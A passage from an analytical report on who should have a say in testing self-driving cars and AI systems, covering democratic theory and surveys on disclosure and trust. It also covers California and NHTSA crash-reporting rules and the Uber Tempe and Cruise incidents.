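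Most defenders of the all-affected principle narrow it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) counts only a person's interests in developing and governing their own life, and gives a stronger claim to those whose interests are more deeply affected. In a road test of self-driving cars, a pedestrian who could lose a leg would have a strong claim, while a resident who finds the cars ugly would have none. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) includes people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This works well for a road test, because officials know roughly who uses the road. It works less well for the release of an AI model that can take over a company network, because almost every organisation with a network is a foreseeable victim.

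Giving people influence in proportion to their stake is common. Fung and Gray mention parent-teacher associations, which are normally open to a school's parents and teachers but not to the whole neighbourhood. Dahl worried that the same reasoning might give a larger voice to people who pay more tax. In testing, a company that has spent billions on its cars could claim the largest stake. Warren's restriction partly deals with this, because a company's profits don't count as anyone's interest in governing their own life, though an engineer's job might.

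Being deeply affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to be heard. Warren discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of several people who want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice affects the rejected suitors a great deal, but they have no right to vote on it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments for global democracy don't specify clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. The case for a say in road testing is easier to make because the harm is physical and the company imposes it on people going about their business.

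Some theorists prefer a rival principle that gives a say only to people whom the state compels to obey. This has an odd result in California, where manufacturers would have a claim because they must obey the testing rules, but pedestrians would have no more claim than any other citizen.

### Knowledge and legitimacy

One argument for giving people outside the company a say is that they encounter failures its designers don't imagine. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing. People who walked in the area could have told them that this happened. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about software that helps decide where to place children in care. Caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves understand the problem in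 ways that designers do not, so a system designed without them may make harmful decisions.

This argument depends on the claim that people with different backgrounds find different faults, which researchers can test. It favours people with unusual experience, such as wheelchair users, road crews and safety drivers, even if they live far from the test and have nothing to lose from it. A retired road worker from Ohio could tell Nuro how crews lay out cones. The argument gives Nuro a reason to ask him but doesn't give him a right to decide, and Nuro no longer needs to ask him if it can learn the same thing from recordings.

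Legitimacy has two meanings in these arguments. In democratic theory, a government has the right to impose a decision only if the people affected had a part in making it. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues on this basis that citizens should deliberate on the goals of AI systems and how people can get redress, because otherwise an unaccountable elite will decide. In the psychological sense, legitimacy is people's willingness to accept a decision, and those who lose accept it more readily if somebody listened to them first.

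Experimental evidence supports the psychological claim. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave students a task with a target and varied whether and when they could comment on the target. Students who commented before the experimenter set it rated the procedure as fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when it made no difference, still rated it as fairer than those who could not comment. This is encouraging for officials who want people to accept a decision, but it also means that people can feel fairly treated even when their comments have no effect.

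Acceptance can also rise without any consultation. *Social Perception of Autonomous Mobility*, a survey of places in Switzerland that had tried self-driving public transport, cites research suggesting that people accept the vehicles more after a trial because they get used to them. Residents who have stopped complaining about test cars may therefore never have had a fair chance to object.

### How the lists differ

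The table applies the four arguments to a driverless test like Nuro's.

| Group | Consent | Effect of the decision | Knowledge | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Can give it themselves | Large | What the ride is like | Can stop riding |
| Pedestrians and cyclists nearby | Need a substitute | Large | How the cars treat them | Have to live with the cars |
| Road crews | Need a substitute, perhaps through a union | Large | How construction zones change | Have to live with the cars |
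| Taxi and truck drivers elsewhere | Not exposed to the test | Large if they lose work | How professionals drive | Likely to oppose the decision |
| Children | Cannot normally give it alone | Large | How children use streets | Rarely able to protest effectively |
| Older and disabled people | Can usually give it as passengers, but need a substitute as pedestrians | Large, as they may gain mobility or face cars that misjudge them | Failures that few others meet | Depends on whether the service suits them |
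| Residents who never meet the cars | Not exposed to the test | Small | Little | Elect the government that decides |

Taxi drivers in another city have a strong claim to a say in driverless-car tests if everyone affected should have one, but no claim if only people whose consent is needed should. If officials invite people for their knowledge, one blind pedestrian may be more useful than ten sighted ones, because most pedestrians know much the same things. If officials want a substitute for consent, the ten matter because they bear most of the risk. Officials who announce that they will consult "the community" still have to decide whom to include and on what grounds.

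The lists of people who might have a say also change with the system under test. AISI ran its Zero Energy exercise inside a simulated network, so there were no bystanders whose consent it might have needed. People who defend hospital or company networks still had relevant knowledge, and the results affected almost anyone who depends on those networks.

### Children, parents and carers

Children are the hardest group to give a say in testing. They can't vote and usually can't give legal consent, but they cross roads used by driverless cars and talk to chatbots. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives every child capable of forming views the right to express them freely "in all matters affecting the child". Governments must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Children also have the right to be heard, directly or through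 a representative, in judicial and administrative proceedings that affect them.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard on matters that affect them, but not to decide those matters. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, explained in General Comment No. 12 (2009) that the article sets no minimum age and that governments should presume a child can form views. The Committee also applies the right to groups of children, such as the pupils of a school. A test of driverless cars outside a school plainly affects its pupils, but it is less clear whether a company's permit application counts as an administrative proceeding under the article. The Convention binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, but not California, because the United States has not ratified it.

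Parents normally speak for their children. Goodin thinks that a guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them, and that parents usually meet both conditions, though he notes that grandparents might be more disinterested. Parents can fail to meet either condition when AI systems and robots are tested. A parent may not know that the children cut across a car park on the way home, or what a teenager tells a chatbot at night. A parent may also want the robotaxi because it will save an hour of driving each afternoon, while the child has to walk past it. The Committee warned of such conflicts of interest and insisted that a representative convey the child's own views.

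A nine-year-old can explain how she judges whether a car has detected her but can't weigh a small risk of death against cheaper transport. It seems reasonable to ask children what they do and what frightens them, and to require a parent's permission if a test enrols them directly. Van de Poel's condition on vulnerable people would allow keeping children out of a test altogether, but this could leave them worse off later, because the cars will encounter children after launch whether or not the company tested for it. Engineers can do some of this testing on a closed course with child-sized dummies.

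Adults with disabilities and older people can usually speak for themselves, and officials should assume that they will rather than rely on carers, whose interests may differ from theirs. A care-home manager may judge a lifting robot by how much staff time it saves, while a resident may mind being handled by a machine. A company that has consulted only a care home's staff hasn't consulted its residents, although a representative is better than nobody when someone can't express a view.

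### Whether lay people can judge

An obvious objection to giving the public a say in testing is that testing is technical and most people know nothing about it. The usual reply is that some of the questions involved are about values rather than measurement. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) treats how to test for discrimination, and with what data, as technical questions, but treats what counts as problematic discrimination as a normative question that depends on the law and norms of the field.

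California's mileage requirement raises both technical questions and questions of value. Suppose a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash. If crashes occur at random and at a steady rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about three divided by the number of miles, so the car could still crash about once every 17,000 miles. A lay panel should not vote on that calculation, but statisticians have no special authority to decide how many crashes the state should tolerate, or whether a good average can excuse worse results for wheelchair users. The meaning of success is also open to argument. Reed, in *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, asks students whether the aim of introducing self-driving cars is to save more lives, to give people more autonomy or to achieve some ratio of the two.

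Technical and moral questions aren't always easy to separate. The choice of 95% confidence is partly moral, because a stricter level means more testing and a later launch, while a looser one means a greater chance of approving a dangerous car. Advocates heard that New York's bias audits leave out disability because it would be too hard to measure, so a technical difficulty decided which applicants the audits would protect. If experts alone sort the questions into technical and moral ones, they can settle many of the moral ones without noticing. It would be better for experts to list their choices and explain what would follow from each alternative, so that other people can challenge those choices.

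Judgements about value also depend on facts. A panel that greatly overestimates how often driverless cars crash may demand a standard that keeps a safer car off the road. Evidence and time to discuss it would help, though they can't guarantee a sensible answer. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine lay people's moral intuitions with expert judgement when deciding how a car should behave. The same combination makes sense for deciding how safe the car must be.

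### Unrepresentative panels and delay

The people who turn up to a hearing tend to have spare time or strong opinions. This is a serious problem if officials treat their agreement as everyone's consent, but much less of one if officials want their knowledge, because a cyclist's report of a fault is useful even if she is nothing like the average cyclist. Choosing a panel by lottery can make it more representative, but a small panel may then include no wheelchair users. A regulator that wants both representative consent and specific knowledge may need to run two exercises.

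Organisations often claim to speak for people who can't take part. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) recommends involving civil society groups that can represent prisoners awaiting trial when a court plans to use software to predict whether they will reoffend, and involving cancer patients directly when a system will help to diagnose or treat them. Prisoners may have less opportunity than patients to speak for themselves. A group that speaks for others should be able to show how it learned their views.

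Delay is a more serious objection. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) expects self-driving vehicles to reduce accidents caused by driver error and to help people who can't drive. If a system would prevent 100 deaths a year, a three-month delay would lead to about 25 deaths. The people who would die can't know this in advance, so they won't come to a hearing to oppose the delay.

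However, the calculation assumes that the system is as safe as its maker believes, which is what the tests are supposed to establish. It also assumes that consultation delays the launch, when much of it could take place while the company is still testing on a closed course. Accidents cause delay too. Uber suspended its road tests for about nine months after Herzberg's death. Some consultations do take too long, and opponents can use them to block a technology they dislike for other reasons, but a fixed deadline limits this. Blind people who want robotaxis sooner are also affected, so a consultation that hears only from worried pedestrians leaves out people with a strong interest in an early launch.

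Some people raised a practical version of this objection to the FDA's emergency medicine rules. The provisions on community consultation and public disclosure drew more comments than any others. Most commenters supported them, but some thought researchers would find them impossible to carry out. The FDA kept the provisions when it finalised the rules in 1996.

### Participation as cover

A company can invite people to comment on a decision it has already made, ignore them and then cite their attendance as evidence of public support. Arnstein's ladder ranks such consultation below any real share of power. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment helps explain why it can still win acceptance, since people may feel better treated even when their comments come too late to change anything. The danger is greatest where officials seek acceptance for its own sake, because a consultation that cannot change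 the decision may produce almost as much acceptance as a real one and costs less.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that organisations disclose how often their systems fail for different groups, where their data are incomplete and what they did after incidents. The people affected could then help to review and correct a system, rather than being "merely subjects of opinion gathering". Such disclosure makes faults harder to hide, but people who can see a fault still need a way to make the organisation act on it.

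A right to block tests gives the public a say in testing. Fortune's *Self-driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015) proposed that the law should require review boards for self-driving cars, like the boards that approve medical research, with members from the companies, the public, government, law and ethics. A public member with a vote on a board that can refuse a test has far more influence than someone who submits a comment. But the proposal attached the boards to the companies, and a company that picks or pays the members may end up with a board that never refuses. It would be safer for a regulator to appoint the members and publish the reasons for their decisions.

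Outsiders can check whether a consultation was genuine. Officials should be able to show that they held it before the decision, that another outcome was possible and that they answered the main objections in writing. People who doubt that a consultation is genuine may do better to stay away, because taking part lends the decision some of their credibility. The Teamsters asked a court to throw out California's testing rules, which would have been harder if the union had publicly helped to write them.

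## Surveys and experiments on whether disclosure raises trust

Companies that publish information about their testing usually hope it will make people trust them more. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from opinion polls, which measure how people feel about self-driving cars or AI companies but rarely show them anything about a test. Researchers have also run some experiments, but hardly any vary what people learn about testing.

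### Fear of self-driving cars

AAA, the American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Its *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that the share who said they would be too afraid rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*, the April poll reached 1,014 people by phone and had a margin of error of four points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise.

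It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to Tempe, because AAA blamed "high profile incidents" in general and its figures also changed a lot at other times. The table adds the early 2017 figure from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) and later figures from Automotive Fleet and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

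| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The share of people who were afraid fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, both larger changes than the one after Tempe. The 2023 jump surprised AAA's director of automotive research. The Tempe crash probably frightened people, but AAA had no comparison group that hadn't heard about it, so nobody knows how the figures would have moved without it. The fall from 66% to 61% in the latest of these polls is small enough to be due to chance.

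Between 2018 and 2025, fear of self-driving cars and trust in them both fell, and more drivers were neither trusting nor afraid. In April 2018, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 7% were unsure. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that only 13% would trust one by January 2025, which leaves about 26% who were neither trusting nor afraid. Part of the change may come from the survey method, since AAA phoned people in 2018 and surveyed most respondents online in 2025. People may find it easier to tick "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer.

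The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by AAA, runs a separate survey of about 2,000 drivers a year and shows them a video about the different levels of automation before they answer. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers' trust in systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision rose, while their trust in fully self-driving cars and their comfort with robotaxis fell. The foundation suggests that news stories about robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have contributed to the fall, though it did not test this. If the stories did contribute, information about failures can lower trust, but that is not a reason to withhold it.

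### Experience and knowledge

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of the few who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). This doesn't show that riding made them comfortable, because people who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride.

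Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade, asked robotaxi riders directly whether their view had changed, and 83% said it had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence, though it relies on people's memory of their earlier views and leaves out those too frightened to ride. Cox and Pew also seem to have reached quite different people, since about one in five of Cox's respondents had ridden in a robotaxi.

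One safe ride is weak evidence that a car is safe, because even a car ten times as dangerous as an ordinary driver would nearly always cover a few miles without a crash. Test results covering hundreds of thousands of miles are far more informative, but the surveys of riders don't show whether people would find those results as reassuring as a smooth ride.

People who know more about self-driving cars also tend to view them more favourably. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of industry and non-profit groups, commissioned a poll of 1,200 American adults in early 2020. Sixty per cent said they would trust self-driving cars more if they better understood how the technology worked, 58% if they could ride in one, and 54% if the cars needed government approval, much as human drivers need a licence. PAVE concluded that distrust comes from a lack of knowledge and experience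 rather than from incidents such as the Tempe crash.

Those answers are people's predictions about their own reactions, and it is easy to agree that one would trust something more if one understood it. The coalition's industry members also have an interest in the conclusion that the public needs education rather than safer cars. In the same poll, 19% of respondents thought they could buy a fully driverless car in 2020, when none was for sale. The figure was 59% among people whose own cars had a remote parking system and 44% among owners of cars with automatic emergency braking. Owners of cars with advanced features were more often wrong on this point, yet they tended to rate their knowledge more highly than other people did. They also tended to see more advantages in self-driving cars.

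Only 25% of PAVE's respondents said they would trust self-driving cars more if the cars travelled below 25 mph, and 51% disagreed. But pedestrians are much less likely to die when hit by a slow car. A regulator who cared only about trust would therefore choose an approval stamp over a speed limit, even if the speed limit protected more people.

Testing matters to some people who distrust automated cars. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Users' Understanding of Automated Vehicles and Perception to Improve Traffic Safety* (2019) surveyed 3,349 people and then interviewed 93 of them about their answers. Interviewees said that the cars had performed unreliably, that companies had not tested them enough on today's roads, and that there were too many unknown hazards for the cars to detect. A published test record could address such complaints by showing how thorough the testing had been, though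 it might also confirm that it was inadequate.

### Support for publishing test results

Polls on AI ask about disclosure more directly. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, reports that 89% support requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supports independent review before release. Verasight's press release about the poll (2026) describes the requirement as covering all internal safety testing, which would be a far broader duty, and respondents may have had either version in mind, or neither.

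With 89% in favor, most Americans probably want publication regardless of the question's exact wording. It is less clear how much thought respondents had given it. In the same poll, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, so many respondents seem ready to back strong measures against these companies in general. People might also answer differently if told that some results could help an attacker.

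Verasight also found that 43% thought regulations proposed by AI companies were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. That distrust helps explain the support for disclosure, but it could persist after companies comply, because people who doubt what a company says may also doubt the test results it publishes. Independent review may therefore do more to raise trust than publication by the company itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, though that question concerned standards and not publication.

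The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety reported in *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that 78% of respondents want self-driving car companies to have to report crashes and incidents to the US Department of Transportation. In the same poll, 74% wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their vehicles can operate safely and keep the vehicles within them. The group commissioned the poll to influence a bill in Congress, and it also quotes higher figures, 93% and 89%, that leave out people without a stated position. Reports to the department are disclosed to the public only if the department publishes them.

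In the same poll, 61% said that a government safety standard binding on every company would settle their worries. Of these polls' results, that figure and PAVE's 54% come closest to measuring whether official checks would raise trust, but in both cases people were guessing how they would react.

### Experiments on messages, lights and certificates

Experimenters can do better by choosing at random what each participant learns. In spring 2020, about 940 Americans recruited online each read one of eight short messages about either a self-driving car or its manufacturer. Each message presented its subject as having high or low integrity and as being competent or incompetent. High integrity meant caring about passengers' safety, being open and transparent, and being concerned with the public interest, and low integrity meant the opposite.

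People who read a high-integrity message rated their intention to use self-driving cars at 4.76 on a seven-point scale, against 4.34 for those who read a low-integrity one. Their support for policies favourable to the cars was 4.02 on a six-point scale, against 3.77. These effects are small, with integrity accounting for 1.7% of the variation in intentions and 1.0% in policy support. Calling the car competent raised intentions by 0.60 points, while calling the manufacturer competent raised them by 0.22, which could be due to chance.

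This experiment doesn't show that transparency will bring a company customers. The messages combined openness with two other virtues, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. They also only asserted that the company or car was open, without giving readers the information an open company would provide. And because nobody read a neutral message, the whole difference might come from the unflattering messages putting people off.

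The same research included three surveys of 2,999 people, for a total of 3,937 participants. In one survey of 1,691 people, belief in the manufacturer's integrity did not predict intention to use self-driving cars once the researchers controlled for belief in the manufacturer's competence and trust in the car itself. Belief that the car could drive well was the best predictor among the trust measures. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that clear evidence of how a car performs would affect people more than a company's reputation for candour.

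Sullivan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Driving Technology and Its Acceptance*, studied reactions to two possible government rules. One would require a visual cue on the car when it is driving itself, and the other would require people to get a certificate before using a self-driving vehicle. The visual cue increased trust in the government but reduced trust in the technology. It made Republicans more willing to accept self-driving vehicles on public roads, while its effect on Democrats was neutral or negative. The certificate increased trust in the government and in other drivers, and raised acceptance in both parties. Combining the two rules raised acceptance most.

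The certificate covers the person using the vehicle, not the vehicle or its tests, so its success is little evidence of whether an auditor's approval of the car would have the same effect. The two parties' different reactions to the visual cue are relevant to disclosure, however. People may read the same information as proof that the government is in control or as a warning that the car is dangerous, depending on what they already think of the government. A poll that reports only a national average would not show this difference.

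Another experiment should come closer to testing disclosure. Andor et al. (2024) registered *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving, Policy Acceptance, and the Role of Cognitive Uncertainty and Stereotyping*, a trial with 3,000 German respondents split equally between a control group and two groups that receive different information about the risks of self-driving cars. They planned to measure how risky people think the cars are, how unsure people are of that judgement, and whether they accept policies on the cars. The trial should usually detect a difference between groups as small as about an eighth of a standard deviation. The registry entry gives a survey period of April and May 2024 but no results.

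Few experiments appear to have compared trust between people who read a company's test results or an auditor's report and people who don't. The experiments above gave people general descriptions, proposed rules or information about risk. There is even less evidence about robots and AI models, although AI developers publish long accounts of their tests. Claims that publishing test results raises or lowers trust are therefore mostly extrapolated from other kinds of evidence.

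### Disclosing the use of AI

One such extrapolation comes from research on people who admit to using AI. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI for a piece of work. This held for several kinds of work and wordings of the disclosure. Critics of transparency can reasonably cite this as a case in which honesty reduced trust.

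Disclosing AI use differs from disclosing AI tests, though. A manager who says AI helped write her report tells readers how she worked, and some will think she should have written it herself, but she gives them no evidence about the report's accuracy. A test result describes how well the system performs, so its effect on trust should depend on the result. Readers who learn that a model gave a wrong answer in 2% of cases might trust it more or less than before, depending on what they expected.

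The visual cue that Sullivan and colleagues studied, a light that comes on when the car drives itself, also discloses that the technology is in use but not how well it drives. The cue reduced trust in the technology, which fits Schilke and Reimann's results. But bystanders can use that information even if it makes them uneasy. A cyclist who knows that the car is driving itself, for example, will not rely on eye contact with the driver.

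Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party revealed the person's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. If the same is true of test failures, a company would lose less trust by publishing a bad result than by having a journalist reveal it. However, the study didn't examine test failures, and its finding gives a company no reason to publish a result that nobody else is likely to find.

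### When more trust is a good result

A rise in trust is good only if the system deserves it, as O'Neill's argument for well-placed trust implies, but most of this research treats a rise as success. Suppose people rate their trust in each of two cars at 4 out of 7 before seeing any test results. The results show that one car is safe and the other isn't, and the ratings change to 5 and 2. Average trust has fallen to 3.5, so disclosure would appear to have failed in an experiment that reported only the average, though people can now choose the safer car. By the same measure, a glossy brochure that raised both ratings to 6 would be a success, even though one of the cars is unsafe.

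The AAA Foundation's driver surveys illustrate this difficulty. Drivers' trust in systems that need constant supervision has risen, and the foundation notes that some drivers misuse these systems by doing other things at the wheel. Such a system may prevent crashes while the driver watches the road and cause them when the driver trusts it enough to look away. The survey doesn't show whether the added trust is the kind that leads drivers to look away.

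*Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025) reports a disconnect between how much people say they trust self-driving vehicles and whether they decide to use them, so relying on surveys of intentions rather than observed behaviour is risky. Telling people about a system may fail to make them more careful with it. In an experiment on human oversight of autonomous systems, participants caught on average only 15% of the errors the experimenter introduced, regardless of how the experimenter described the system's abilities.

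Certificates can also reassure people without being accurate. In laboratory markets with two competing sellers, inaccurate certification has produced higher profits than accurate certification, particularly when competition was intense. Companies may therefore have little reason to ask for stricter certificates, even if the public trusts the lax ones.

A useful experiment on disclosure would use systems whose failure rates the researchers already know, some good and some bad. These could be older software products with several years of records, shown to participants without their names. One group would see the results that the developer published before release, and another would see only the company's general assurances. Both groups would decide how much to rely on each system, with some of their payment at stake. The researchers could then check whether the first group relied more on the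 good systems and less on the bad ones. The same design could compare a long technical document with the short list of checkable claims that O'Neill's argument supports.

Participants in such an experiment would also need something to compare the results with. In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi said they would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. To judge that, they would need both the robotaxi's crash rate and human drivers' crash rate on similar roads.

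## Public records of tests of self-driving cars and robots

In the United States, much of what the public knows about the crashes and mileage of self-driving cars comes from reports that companies must file with two agencies. California's DMV has collected annual reports on road tests since 2014, and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports nationwide since 2021. Both agencies warn that they didn't design these reports for comparing companies.

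### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, any company testing self-driving cars on California's roads had to report each year how many miles its cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, gives the legal definition of a disengagement. A company had to count every time the technology failed and the car stopped driving itself, and every time the safety driver needed to take over immediately to keep the car operating safely, even if nothing had broken.

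Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The companies' reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any driving under a commercial permit. The last omission grew very large. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, and it didn't have to report disengagements for miles driven under its commercial permit.

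Each company also had to judge for itself whether a takeover had been necessary for safety. In its first report, for the 14 months to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. It added that its drivers took over many thousands of times a year and that most of these takeovers were routine. Google replayed events in a simulator and estimated that its cars would have hit something in 13 cases if the driver had not stepped in. A company whose cars drove just as well, but which reported every takeover, would have listed many times more disengagements than Google.

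The companies also drove in different conditions, but journalists still ranked them by miles per disengagement. A company testing new software on wet city streets at night will have more disengagements than one repeating a familiar suburban loop, and it may learn more from them.

### What California collects now

In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that end disengagement reports and replace them with more specific counts.

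| What a company reports | What counts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | The system malfunctions so that it can't drive reliably, and the test driver takes over | Testing with a driver, and commercial service |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
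| Crashes | The same events, in the same format, as the federal government requires | Testing and commercial service |
| Miles travelled | All miles | Testing and commercial service |

These counts leave less to a company's judgement. For example, a car's sensors can measure hard braking without anyone deciding whether it was necessary. Most of the counts cover commercial service as well as testing. The DMV had previously learned of stranded cars from news reports and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers rang the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now report how long a stranded car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Many of the stops in the power cut might still not count, because the definition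 requires a person to retrieve or drive the car, and Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, according to the California State Assembly's paper.

The new rules may also miss some events that the old ones caught. Suppose a car begins to turn across a cyclist's path and the safety driver steers it away. This was a disengagement under the old rules, but it now counts only if the company decides that the system malfunctioned or its performance degraded. Many engineers would say that the system simply made a bad decision. If the driver then steers without braking hard, the event may go unreported. The hard-braking rule also excludes streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where many encounters with pedestrians happen.

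Police officers in California can now issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it has no obvious way to know if a company fails to pass one on. The rules also set no penalty for the violation. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the DMV's rules do not change (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

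### NHTSA's Standing General Order

The Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021, requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash is reportable if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Companies must report alleged crashes even if they haven't verified them.

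The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

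The third amendment removed the one-day reporting deadline and the duty to file a report in months without crashes. Companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits a self-driving car and does little damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version drops some crashes and does little about companies that underreport. The narrower rules also make trends harder to interpret, since they could cause a fall in reported crashes after June 2025.

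NHTSA puts the reports on its website and updates them every month. Companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened. The narrative matters most to outsiders because without it they can learn that a car hit a fixed object at 8 mph but not why.

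NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and kept it unchanged. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but the agency refused because it would delay the reports, and said that it also checks police reports, news stories and complaints. It also refused to collect total mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for a company's mileage when it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for an agency deciding which crashes to investigate, but it leaves the public without a crash rate. NHTSA also warns that some totals in its charts exceed the true number of crashes when several sources or companies report the same event. The agency plans to turn the order, which otherwise lapses in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

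### Uber in Tempe

Neither of these records covered Uber's tests in Arizona, where one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. In December 2016 Uber ran self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit, which would have required it to file crash and disengagement reports. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Uber obtained a California permit in 2017, but it didn't have to report its Arizona miles to California.

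Days after Herzberg's death, the *New York Times* reported, citing internal documents, that Uber was struggling to meet its Arizona target of 13 miles per intervention by a safety driver. Waymo's figure in California was about 5,600 miles per disengagement. The two companies may well have counted differently, but a gap this large would have given an official good reason to ask questions.

The first evidence that the police released was misleading. In a video from the car's dashboard camera, Herzberg seems to emerge from near-total darkness, and Tempe's police chief said that the crash would have been difficult to avoid. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had the car's own data, gave a very different account. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as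 a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left it registered an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Investigators found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves.

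Publishing those 37 incidents might not have warned anybody, since in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. Information about how Uber ran its tests would have been more useful. An expert who knew that the company had switched off the car's factory-installed automatic braking, left one person to watch the road and not designed its system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks could have seen the danger before anyone died. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit an assessment of their safety measures before testing. Submitting one was voluntary at the time. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not to submit such an assessment.

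### Cruise in San Francisco

By 2023 both reporting systems existed and applied to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October, less than two months after California's utilities commission let Cruise expand its service in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

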